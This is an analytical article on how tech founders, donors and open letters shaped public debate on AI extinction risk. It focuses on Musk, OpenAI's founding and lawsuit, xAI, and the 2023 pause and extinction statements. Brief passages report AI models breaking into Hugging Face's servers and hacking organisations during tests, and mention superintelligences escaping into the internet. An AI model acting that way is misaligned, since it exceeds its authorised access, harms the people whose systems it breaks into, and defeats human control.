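# Technology Entrepreneurs as Public Voices on AI Risk and Humanity's Long-Term Future

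## How business founders came to be heard on the future of humanity

Since about 2014, a small number of technology entrepreneurs (founders, chief executives and major investors) have been among the best-known speakers on whether artificial intelligence endangers humanity and what humanity's future should look like. Some warn of the danger, while others dismiss the warnings or promise abundance. The same person can also warn of disaster and promise abundance. In February 2024, for example, Axios's *Behind the Curtain* quoted Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% and thought that otherwise things would go "really, really great".

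An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed half the world's people would count only if the survivors could never rebuild. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or surpasses people across most intellectual tasks. A single system that could do the work of a tax lawyer, a chemist and a translator would come close. ABC News, in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), calls AGI "a loosely defined term", so executives who give different dates for its arrival may mean different systems. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

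### Two mathematicians and a founder

Warnings about intelligent machines are older than the companies whose founders now voice them. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester. He reasoned that thinking machines would surpass human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He did not explain how this would happen or propose a remedy.

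Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained how a machine could outplay its programmer. He did so in a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He used the example of programs that play checkers. A simple program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as captured pieces and mobility. A learning program also reviews the record of past games and changes the weights to those that best fit the winning games. After ten to twenty hours of this, Wiener reported, such a program could beat the person who wrote it, who no longer understood many of the steps behind its play.

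Speed makes this dangerous because a machine may finish its task before anyone has worked out what it is doing, and an off switch is little help if the operator learns too late that it is needed. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure in advance that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He gave the example of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output until unsold bottles bankrupt the owner. In a graver example, a military machine learns from war games and wins on points at the cost of national survival. Researchers now use the term "alignment" for the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend.

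In most of Wiener's examples, the machine pursues exactly the objective that people gave it, and the harm comes from how badly they stated it. ABC News has summarised him as warning that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives. That summary has some basis, because he doubted that full intelligence and full obedience could go together and compared the machine to a clever slave who ends up running the master's household. He rarely gave dates. Friends in the field expected a program that could play master chess within 10 to 25 years, but Wiener, who was no chess expert, declined to make a prediction. He did think he had a duty to speak, and IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his account of deciding to move from the greatest secrecy to the greatest publicity about the dangers of new technology.

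In April 2000, the magazine *Wired* published an early warning from an entrepreneur, *Why the future doesn't need us*, by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation in a hotel bar with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics differed from earlier dangers because a robot, an engineered microbe or a molecular machine might copy itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and protected information. The new technologies would require only knowledge, so a handful of people might do damage that had once taken a state.

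Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons and the 1993 treaty on chemical weapons then built on that decision. He admitted that relinquishment would be difficult because companies were developing the new technologies for sale. Inspectors would have to check commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrecy.

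The essay is weaker on probabilities. Joy made no estimate himself, but cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Unlike Wiener, Joy did give dates. He thought intelligent robots were possible by 2030. He also thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build products molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years, but it did not happen in that time.

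Joy knew that specialists had already covered much of this ground. Acquaintances told him that universities were full of bioethicists and that his worries were nothing new. He replied that he came to the subject "as a generalist", and asked whether all the expert writing had reached anybody. Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, reported that summer that Joy's own essay was getting a lot of buzz and that he had repeated his concerns on CNN and at Aspen Institute forums. Karin also mentioned that Joy had co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee. Much of the essay's material came from Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, all of whom Joy credited. Apart from its call for relinquishment, the essay was new largely because a founder of Sun was expressing these fears.

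### The donors

Interest in a magazine essay fades, so people needed salaries to keep working on the question of humanity's future for decades. Many of those salaries came from fortunes made in technology companies.

According to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in the year of Joy's essay, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. An early project was a programming language to help create a superhuman AI, but the institute's stated mission now is to make such systems safer. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became a key donor and public advocate between 2004 and 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In those years the institute also moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and launched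 the Singularity Summit, where AI researchers met futurists.

Thiel's gifts probably mattered more for their timing than their size. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Top Contributors* lists the Thiel Foundation among past supporters, with $1.627 million. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gave almost exactly as much, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he finances, gave another $3.4 million. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker set up by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave by far the most, $15.9 million.

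Tallinn helped found institutes as well as fund them. He started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England, with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, according to CSER's *Jaan Tallinn*. In May 2014 he was one of five founding members of the Future of Life Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its launch panel included Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, and the actor Alan Alda, according to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn reports that his donations funded $51 million in grants that year.

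Moskovitz and Tuna give on a larger scale. Their fortune supplied most of the $7 billion that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given to all causes, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. One grant of $160 million went to a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a rough tally from public information, gives a somewhat higher figure for 2025 of about $400 million, more than all the other funders on its list combined.

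Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the organisation took up the subject about ten years ago, when outsiders found it strange, because it involved "a low probability, but a really big outcome". By this reasoning, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that kills eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, makes the expected loss much larger, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. A longtermist might therefore spend a million dollars on slightly reducing the risk of extinction rather than on malaria nets, though Coefficient also funds global health. The probability is the weakest part of the calculation. There were no past superintelligences to help anyone choose between one in a thousand and one in a million, and the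 second figure reduces the expected deaths to eight thousand.

Because so many of the institutes that share this worry have the same funder, a critic can fairly give less weight to their number, but this doesn't weaken their arguments. The donors' interests are mixed. Tallinn, who has spent heavily on warnings about AI, was also an investor director of DeepMind, according to SCAI's conference biography *Jaan Tallinn*.

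### Bostrom's book

The arguments reached Silicon Valley's leaders through *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. It was dense but became a bestseller. Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which he had founded in the mid-2000s with money from James Martin, a futurist and technology millionaire.

Bostrom observes that humans dominate other animals because of their brains, although many animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws. A machine with greater general intelligence than ours could therefore become very powerful. It might also arrive abruptly if an AI learned to improve itself and each improvement made it better at finding the next, a process called an intelligence explosion. The machine would then have roughly the advantage over people that people now have over gorillas, and people would survive only if someone had carefully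 managed its development beforehand. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile, Khatchadourian (2015) called the intelligence explosion speculative. He credited Bostrom less with new ideas than with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of thought from the margins of academia, much of it from internet discussion groups of the 1990s.

Khatchadourian wrote that Bostrom came to be regarded as a sage in Silicon Valley. Elon Musk promoted the book on Twitter, and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, recommended it during a talk in China. Bostrom spoke at Google's headquarters and to a presidential commission in Washington. The Future of Humanity Institute's website listed Gates's praise for the book first, Musk's second, and that of Nils Nilsson, a career AI researcher, third.

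Many AI researchers were unconvinced. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and another leading researcher compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. They had some reason for doubt in 2015, when AI systems could barely guide a robot through opening a door. That objection is weaker now. In July 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Jaron Lanier, a technology writer and Microsoft researcher, made an objection that does not depend on what machines can do. He thought the whole discussion was a religion expressed in technical terms, a way for people to cope with the human condition. He may have been right about some believers, but their motives do not determine whether Bostrom's reasoning is valid. Khatchadourian also noted that the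 debate took place on blogs and in the popular press, outside peer-reviewed journals, where a famous founder's recommendation could partly take the place of a referee's report.

### What gives an entrepreneur a hearing

The most obvious reason founders are heard is that they build the technology. A 2024 Axios column asked readers to set aside whether AI would save or destroy humanity and attend to "the actual words from actual creators of it", Amodei's estimate first among them. There is a good case for listening, since staff at a frontier lab see how models behave before anyone else does, and the public learned that Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations during tests because Anthropic disclosed it. But they know more about present systems than about humanity's future, and they have a stake in the claims they make. Joy complained in 2000 that there was no profit in publicising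 the dangers, whereas Scott Rosenberg, an Axios editor, observed in the 2024 column that calling AI immensely powerful, whether for doom or for rescue, puts its makers at the centre of the universe.

Wealthy people can also use their money to help others be heard. Redwood Research, one of the two main outside groups OpenAI asked to analyse the Hugging Face break-in, is a laboratory that Coefficient had helped to start and had given $36 million the previous November. Berger told Smith that this kind of safety infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

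An Axios column noted that the argument between those who fear AI and those who want to speed it up often takes place on X, formerly Twitter. Musk bought the company in 2022, and at the time of the column he was also racing to release his own AI model, so he owned the platform while taking part in the debate and competing with other participants.

Founders' access to governments is less visible. Tallinn served on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI and the Estonian president's academic advisory board, according to SCAI. Such a seat lets a founder argue a case to officials before there is a bill for others to comment on.

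Someone with all four advantages can still have a poor argument, and even a good argument may have no influence on events. Three questions therefore need separate answers for each entrepreneur who has warned, reassured or promised: how did they get a hearing, what did they argue, and what followed?

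## Elon Musk's warnings about AI since 2014

When Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers in August 2014, he ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, which he had founded to settle Mars. He had no AI laboratory and had published no AI research. People listened because he was already famous for other things. Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, mentioned that people occasionally compared him to the comic-book hero Tony Stark. Over the next twelve years, Musk paid for research on AI safety, co-founded OpenAI, left it, sued his former partners and built a competitor, xAI.

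Critics say Musk warned of AI's dangers without arguing the case, then joined the race he had warned about. His defenders answer that his money and fame made a neglected subject respectable, and that he entered the race as a counterweight to less careful companies.

### The warnings of 2014

In two short posts on 3 August 2014, Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and then hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system, so he feared that humanity would start up the machines and then make way for them. He thought this increasingly probable but did not say why. By 2018, according to *AI* (2023), an article from the German broadcaster DW, he was calling AI "far more dangerous than nukes".

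That October, an audience member at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology symposium asked Musk whether he planned to enter the field of AI and whether the technology was close to ready. Musk talked about the danger of AI instead of his plans. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* transcribes his answer, which gives a thin argument for regulation. Musk said that AI was probably the biggest existential threat. He compared the people who build it and expect to control it to the man in stories who mistakenly believes his pentagram and holy water will control the demon. He concluded that there should perhaps be some national and international regulatory oversight.

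Musk labelled the first step a guess. The argument depends on the second, and its only support is the plot of a horror story. The conclusion is modest enough that someone who put the chance of disaster at one in a hundred could accept it. Press reports dropped much of this caution. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, wrote that Musk had warned "in no uncertain terms", although his words included "if I had to guess", "probably" and "increasingly inclined to think".

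His fullest statement of that year was one he did not mean to publish. In November a comment by Musk appeared briefly on Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers debate ideas, beneath a piece featuring the sceptic Jaron Lanier. It was supposed to be private, according to SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, and the site took it down. A forum post, *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, preserved the text. Set out as premises, it runs like this:

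1. Progress in general AI is incredibly fast, at a pace close to exponential.
2. People without direct exposure to groups such as DeepMind have no idea how fast it is.
3. The leading companies recognise the danger and have taken great steps to ensure safety.
4. They believe that they can control digital superintelligences and stop bad ones from escaping into the internet, which nobody has yet shown.
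5. So there is a risk of something seriously dangerous within five years, or ten at most.

Musk gave no measurement for the first premise, and the second means that readers could not check it. As an early investor in DeepMind, he had some claim to inside knowledge, but readers had to take his word for what he had seen there. The third premise is reasonable evidence, since companies seldom take precautions against a danger they think is imaginary. None of the premises supports the dates in the conclusion. Musk also did not explain why a very capable machine would try to escape, or why it would do harm once it had. Bostrom's book, which Musk had recommended, offers an explanation, so perhaps he took the point as given.

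Musk also had to defend this view in person. The journalist Lovely, who has collected technology executives' statements on existential risk, quotes Cade Metz's account in *Genius Makers* of a dinner at Mark Zuckerberg's house in Palo Alto. Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had invited three of his AI specialists, including Yann LeCun, to talk Musk out of his fears. They told Musk that a few misguided voices had warped his views. They said DeepMind's systems could rack up points in games like *Pong* and *Space Invaders* but were useless for anything else, and that anyone could switch them off as easily as a car.

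Musk replied that AI was improving so quickly that it might cross from harmless to dangerous before anyone noticed. This was a better argument than his comparison of AI to summoning a demon. His hosts were describing what the systems could do that year, which did not address his worry about the rate of change. Neither he nor the Facebook researchers could say where the threshold lay or how fast the systems were approaching it. Metz adds that nobody at the table could quite tell whether Musk believed what he was saying or was posturing for some other purpose.

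### What the 2015 gift paid for

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, as did DeepMind's founders. Musk then pledged the institute $10 million. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) announced the gift and listed the magazines and websites that had covered it. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reproduces Musk's explanation that leading AI researchers were saying safety was important and he agreed with them. He had already been warning about AI for five months, so the letter more likely persuaded him that there were serious people to fund than that AI was dangerous.

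The institute set aside about $6 million of the gift for a first round of grants, and nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy followed the process closely, decided that there were more good proposals than money, and added $1,186,000. The institute chose 37 projects. Three of them developed ways for AI systems to learn what people want by watching their behavior. One, at Carnegie Mellon University, aimed to make AI systems explain their decisions. Others dealt with the economic effects of AI, human control of autonomous weapons, and keeping a superintelligence's interests aligned with human values. The institutes at Oxford and Cambridge that Bostrom and Tallinn had helped to found shared £1 million for technical and policy research, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Musk was already an adviser to the Cambridge institute,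 as CSER (2015) mentioned when it welcomed the gift.

This episode is the best evidence for the claim that Musk made the subject respectable. Open Philanthropy described the round as the first set of grants that explicitly sought to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. The winners included Tom Dietterich, then president of the main American society for AI research; Manuela Veloso, one of its past presidents; and Francesca Rossi, who presided over the field's leading international conference. Young researchers choosing a topic could see that established researchers had accepted the funding.

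Musk's gift deserves only partial credit, however, because some money would probably have reached the field within a year or two without him. The researchers had signed their letter before he pledged anything, and Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority in March 2015. Open Philanthropy also thought the research he funded might turn out to be of no use. The institute had advised finalists that requests for under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was one reason the winning projects had relatively little to do with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. As a result, the first large fund for AI safety supported relatively little work on what became the most important AI technique, the one behind ChatGPT and its competitors.

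Open Philanthropy's adviser on the first-round applications was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

### Founding OpenAI and leaving it

Musk has often explained why he helped found OpenAI in 2015, most fully under oath. He sued the company in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He testified that he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. He said Page replied that this would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes his conclusion that the opposite of Google would be "an open-source nonprofit". Musk told the jury that Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, then had all the money, computers and talent.

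As a plaintiff, Musk had every reason to tell this story persuasively, and Fortune (2026) remarked that he traced OpenAI's whole history to a single insult. But his account has some support. Lovely reports that several independent sources describe Page as privately dismissing efforts to prevent extinction by AI in much the same words. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), evidence the parties filed before the trial indicates that Musk and Sam Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook, which they thought were too driven by profit. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million over its first years, lent it his name and contacts, and recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google.

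In July 2017, while still at OpenAI, Musk made his most careful case for regulation in a speech to the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. He said governments usually regulate an industry only after it has hurt people and the public has complained for years. He considered this tolerable for cars, aircraft, food and drugs, because their failures harmed some people but did not threaten society. AI, he argued, endangers civilisation as a whole, so a government that waits for an accident will act too late. He wanted officials to start immediately by finding out what the technology can do.

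This argument is valid, and it improves on Musk's 2014 arguments because it explains why AI might need a different rule from cars. It depends on the claim that AI endangers civilisation as a whole. Musk supported that claim by citing his own exposure to the most advanced systems, as he had in the Edge comment, but neither the governors nor Edge's readers could check this evidence.

That same year, Musk was asking for control of OpenAI. Altman testified that when the founders discussed forming a for-profit company, Musk demanded total initial control and suggested he own 90% of the shares. He later lowered the figure but always wanted a majority. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom, the other founders asked what would happen to that control if he died, and Altman recalled Musk saying it might pass to his children. Altman was a defendant with reasons to put Musk in a bad light,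 but Musk's own emails are harder to discount. OpenAI's lawyer confronted him with messages backing a for-profit structure and a takeover by Tesla, and The Decoder reports that he complained the questions were "designed to trick me". His lawyers said he had never opposed a for-profit subsidiary as long as it served the charity. That may be true, but a Tesla takeover would have put OpenAI inside a company with its own shareholders.

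Musk left OpenAI in February 2018 and explained why at an all-staff meeting. Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that Musk wanted to start his own effort and build AGI very fast because he was "very worried that someone else" would get it first and do the wrong thing with it. Achiam told him at the meeting that this was reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues later gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy, with an inscription praising being a jackass for safety. Amodei, who worked at OpenAI then, presented it.

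Achiam confirmed under questioning by Musk's lawyer that he holds a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million. That gives him a motive to make Musk look dangerous, but his account also makes Musk look sincere, which he had little motive to do. On this evidence, Musk believed in the danger and had concluded that the safest course was to win the race to AGI. Altman testified that the founders started OpenAI partly because they thought no single person should control AGI, however good their intentions. Musk had apparently come to see himself as an exception to that principle.

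### The lawsuit

Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly by building a profit-making business on top of a charity. He also claimed, in filings described in *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already reached a form of AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so a great deal of money now depended on how the term was defined.

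Musk testified that AI "could kill us all" and spoke of a *Terminator* outcome. In 2015 Max Tegmark, the president of the institute that was distributing Musk's gift, had warned that talk of the *Terminator* scenario distracts people from the real issues. Musk also told jurors that he had tried to warn President Obama when AI "was not good enough to seem scary smart", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. This fairly describes the difficulty he faced in the 2010s, but it is somewhat at odds with his 2014 claim that something seriously dangerous might be five years away.

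On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory finding and dismissed his claims the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said that the court had ruled only on a "calendar technicality", as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* records, and that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for western states. He is right that the jury did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's mission. But he is wrong to say that nobody who followed the case could doubt that they had looted a charity, because that question was left undecided and the evidence on it was mixed. Musk's lawyer quoted a private journal in which Brockman wrote that he might gain as much as $1 billion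 from a for-profit OpenAI, while OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the charity now has assets of about $200 billion.

OpenAI said Musk had commercial reasons for the suit, which he brought once ChatGPT had succeeded and he had a competing company to promote. His other litigation gives this some support. xAI separately sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed the case on 15 June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to take them. In September Musk asked to drop a dispute with Apple over its App Store but kept the connected claims against OpenAI, according to AppleInsider's *Musk doesn't get to just walk away from his Apple lawsuit* (2026). None of this rules out that Musk is sincerely concerned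 about OpenAI's mission, or that his criticism is right.

### xAI as a counterweight

In 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on their most powerful models. He also launched xAI that year, which builds the Grok models. The defence of launching xAI is the one Achiam heard in 2018. If other companies are going to build AGI whatever Musk does, staying out leaves the result to them, whereas a careful competitor might build it first. This reasoning holds only if the new company is more careful than its competitors, because otherwise it just makes everyone hurry.

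Musk told the jury that a machine much cleverer than people is like a "very smart child", an argument that fits this defence. Parents cannot control the child once it has grown up, he said, but they can instil honesty, integrity and goodness beforehand. The premises are that AI will outgrow human control, that its makers can still give it lasting values, and that the right values will keep people safe. He offered no evidence that makers can instil such values, a problem alignment researchers have been working on since his own grants of 2015. Parents also start with a human child, whereas AI developers do not. The comparison gives people who accept it a reason to build AI themselves so that they can shape its values, while his 2014 comparison of AI to a demon implied that they should not build it.

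xAI has shown little sign of the extra care that the defence requires. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a system card, the report on safety testing that its main competitors normally publish with a major new model. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic complained in public. xAI published a card about six weeks after the release, together with a framework for managing risks that it had promised for earlier in the year. That July the Future of Life Institute, whose first grants Musk had paid for, graded the leading companies on safety and gave xAI a D. Nobody did well, and Anthropic came top with a C+, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the laboratories that Musk wanted to offset, both scored higher than xAI.

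xAI's corporate form does not help the defence either. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy put it to the jury that a man who truly believed AGI belonged in an open-source charity would have set up his own company as one, and Musk set up xAI to make a profit. The Decoder adds that xAI appears to have distilled OpenAI's models, which means training its own system on the answers that theirs produce. Distillation is a quick way to catch up with a competitor, and does nothing in itself to make the result safer.

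Musk has been more consistent on regulation. In August 2024 he said that California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models, including xAI, to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the state's governor vetoed it. Musk has also urged restraint, telling the British prime minister Rishi Sunak in 2023 that AI needed a "referee" but that governments should not rush in with rules that inhibit its benefits. xAI has since gone to court against another Californian law, which requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. A district judge refused to block the law, and the state is defending that decision before the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The law has little to do with extinction, so xAI's challenge does not flatly contradict Musk's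 warnings, but it does resist a demand for information, and Musk told US governors in 2017 that officials must first learn what is going on inside AI companies.

Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, told DW in 2023 that Musk was diverting attention to things "often in the realm of science fiction". Musk's reply to Zuckerberg and his speech to the governors both contain an argument, so the charge that he offers none is too strong. But he has supported the crucial premise, that AI could escape human control and destroy civilisation, mostly with comparisons and reports of what he has privately seen.

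Musk's best-known statement of 2026 was the three-word post quoted in the headline of Brewster (2026), *'Dario is right'*. He was endorsing an essay, published by Amodei on 12 September, that called on the industry to slow the pace at which it makes models more capable. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported the essay alongside the resignation days earlier of an Anthropic employee who accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives". Altman had already agreed with Amodei in a post on X. Musk's post sided with a man who had once handed out a trophy for standing up to Musk's plan to race, but it gave no argument and did not promise that xAI would slow down. Twelve days later, Prior (2026), in *Musk Backs Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, considered what the post meant for Tesla and xAI.

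## The two open letters of 2023 and the objection that they distract from present harms

Musk issued most of his warnings alone, but in March 2023 he and thousands of others signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction, which the heads of three frontier labs signed. Critics objected that such warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already does through bias, exploited labour and surveillance.

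### The call for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made a fairly narrow request. It called for a pause only in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, and companies could go on selling their existing products. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every leading company. If the companies did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Companies and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that everyone followed them.

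The institute called for a pause because, it argued, labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. It warned that these systems might flood the public with propaganda, take people's jobs and eventually replace humans. It said developers should build them only when confident that the risks were manageable, and it did not think they could be confident yet. OpenAI had written that labs might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and the institute argued that this point had come.

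The weakest part of the case is the six-month length of the proposed pause. The Future of Life Institute gave no reason to think researchers could learn enough in that time, and it conceded in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) that the government measures it wanted would take longer. The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was also vague. The institute suggested measuring power by the computation used in a training run, but the letter set no threshold.

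Staff at the institute wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that Musk had no role in drafting it. Musk's foundation, however, had given the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, which made it the largest listed donor that year, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

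Journalists presented the letter as largely Musk's anyway. Reuters called it a "Musk-backed campaign", and Fortune (2023) named Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak in its headline. The early list of signatories also included forged names, among them those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. The institute then began verifying names and now counts 31,810 signatures.

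### Names without reasons

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories of the pause letter. They received answers from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had expected a pause. Most did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". They had signed because they thought the industry was moving too fast and wanted regulators and the public to notice. One hoped the letter would give companies a justification for being cautious. The people who replied may differ from the thousands of signatories who were never contacted, but their answers show that some people signed the letter without accepting its argument.

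The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gave its signatories much less to disagree with. It is 22 words long, and its signatories agree that the danger of AI wiping out humanity should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories on 30 May, the day it was released.

The sentence's brevity made the signatures easier to interpret but left out the reasons. It contains no account of how AI might kill everyone, no probability and no remedy. People who put the chance of extinction at 1% and at 50% could both sign it, even if they wanted entirely different laws.

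The statement could serve its organisers' purpose without giving reasons. They wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A young researcher who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet if she thinks her professors would laugh. Once she has seen a famous scientist's name on the statement, and knows that her professors have seen it too, she can speak at less risk to her career, whether or not her worry is sound.

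A signature is still some evidence, because a layperson has some reason to take a danger seriously if the people who understand the technology best are afraid of it. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who both signed the statement, did much of the work that made deep learning possible. They were also the two most cited computer scientists in the world, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Their expertise is more useful for judging whether developers understand and can control neural networks than for judging whether a loss of control would end in extinction, which also depends on biology, weapons, politics and other subjects that computer scientists do not study.

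Entrepreneurs brought the letters publicity. Struckman and Kupiec observed that the experts' names made the pause letter credible, while only a few public figures, such as Musk and Tegmark, became widely known for signing it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the extinction statement. The organisers listed Hassabis and Amodei under "AI Scientists" and Altman under "Other Notable Figures". Hassabis and Amodei are scientists, but they also run companies that sell AI.

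Companies rarely say that their products might end humanity, so the chief executives' signatures on the May statement looked like an admission against their own interests. Critics suspected a bid for regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the companies it should restrain. They had raised the same suspicion two weeks earlier, when Altman testified to the US Senate. The signatures are weak evidence either way, because a chief executive could sign the statement and start a larger training run the next day. The March letter, by contrast, had asked these companies to pause such runs.

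### What governments took from the letters

No pause followed, and The Decoder later judged that the March letter had no effect on the industry's pace. But in a joint letter from the European Parliament (2023), the members drafting the European Union's AI Act took note of the institute's call and proposed additional rules for general-purpose AI. They rejected some of its "more alarmist statements" but agreed that the speed of change required political action, according to Business Recorder's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control ‘very powerful’ AI systems*. They also wrote that the arrival of powerful AI that anyone could use had made them reconsider their work, so ChatGPT probably did more than the pause letter to prompt their proposal.

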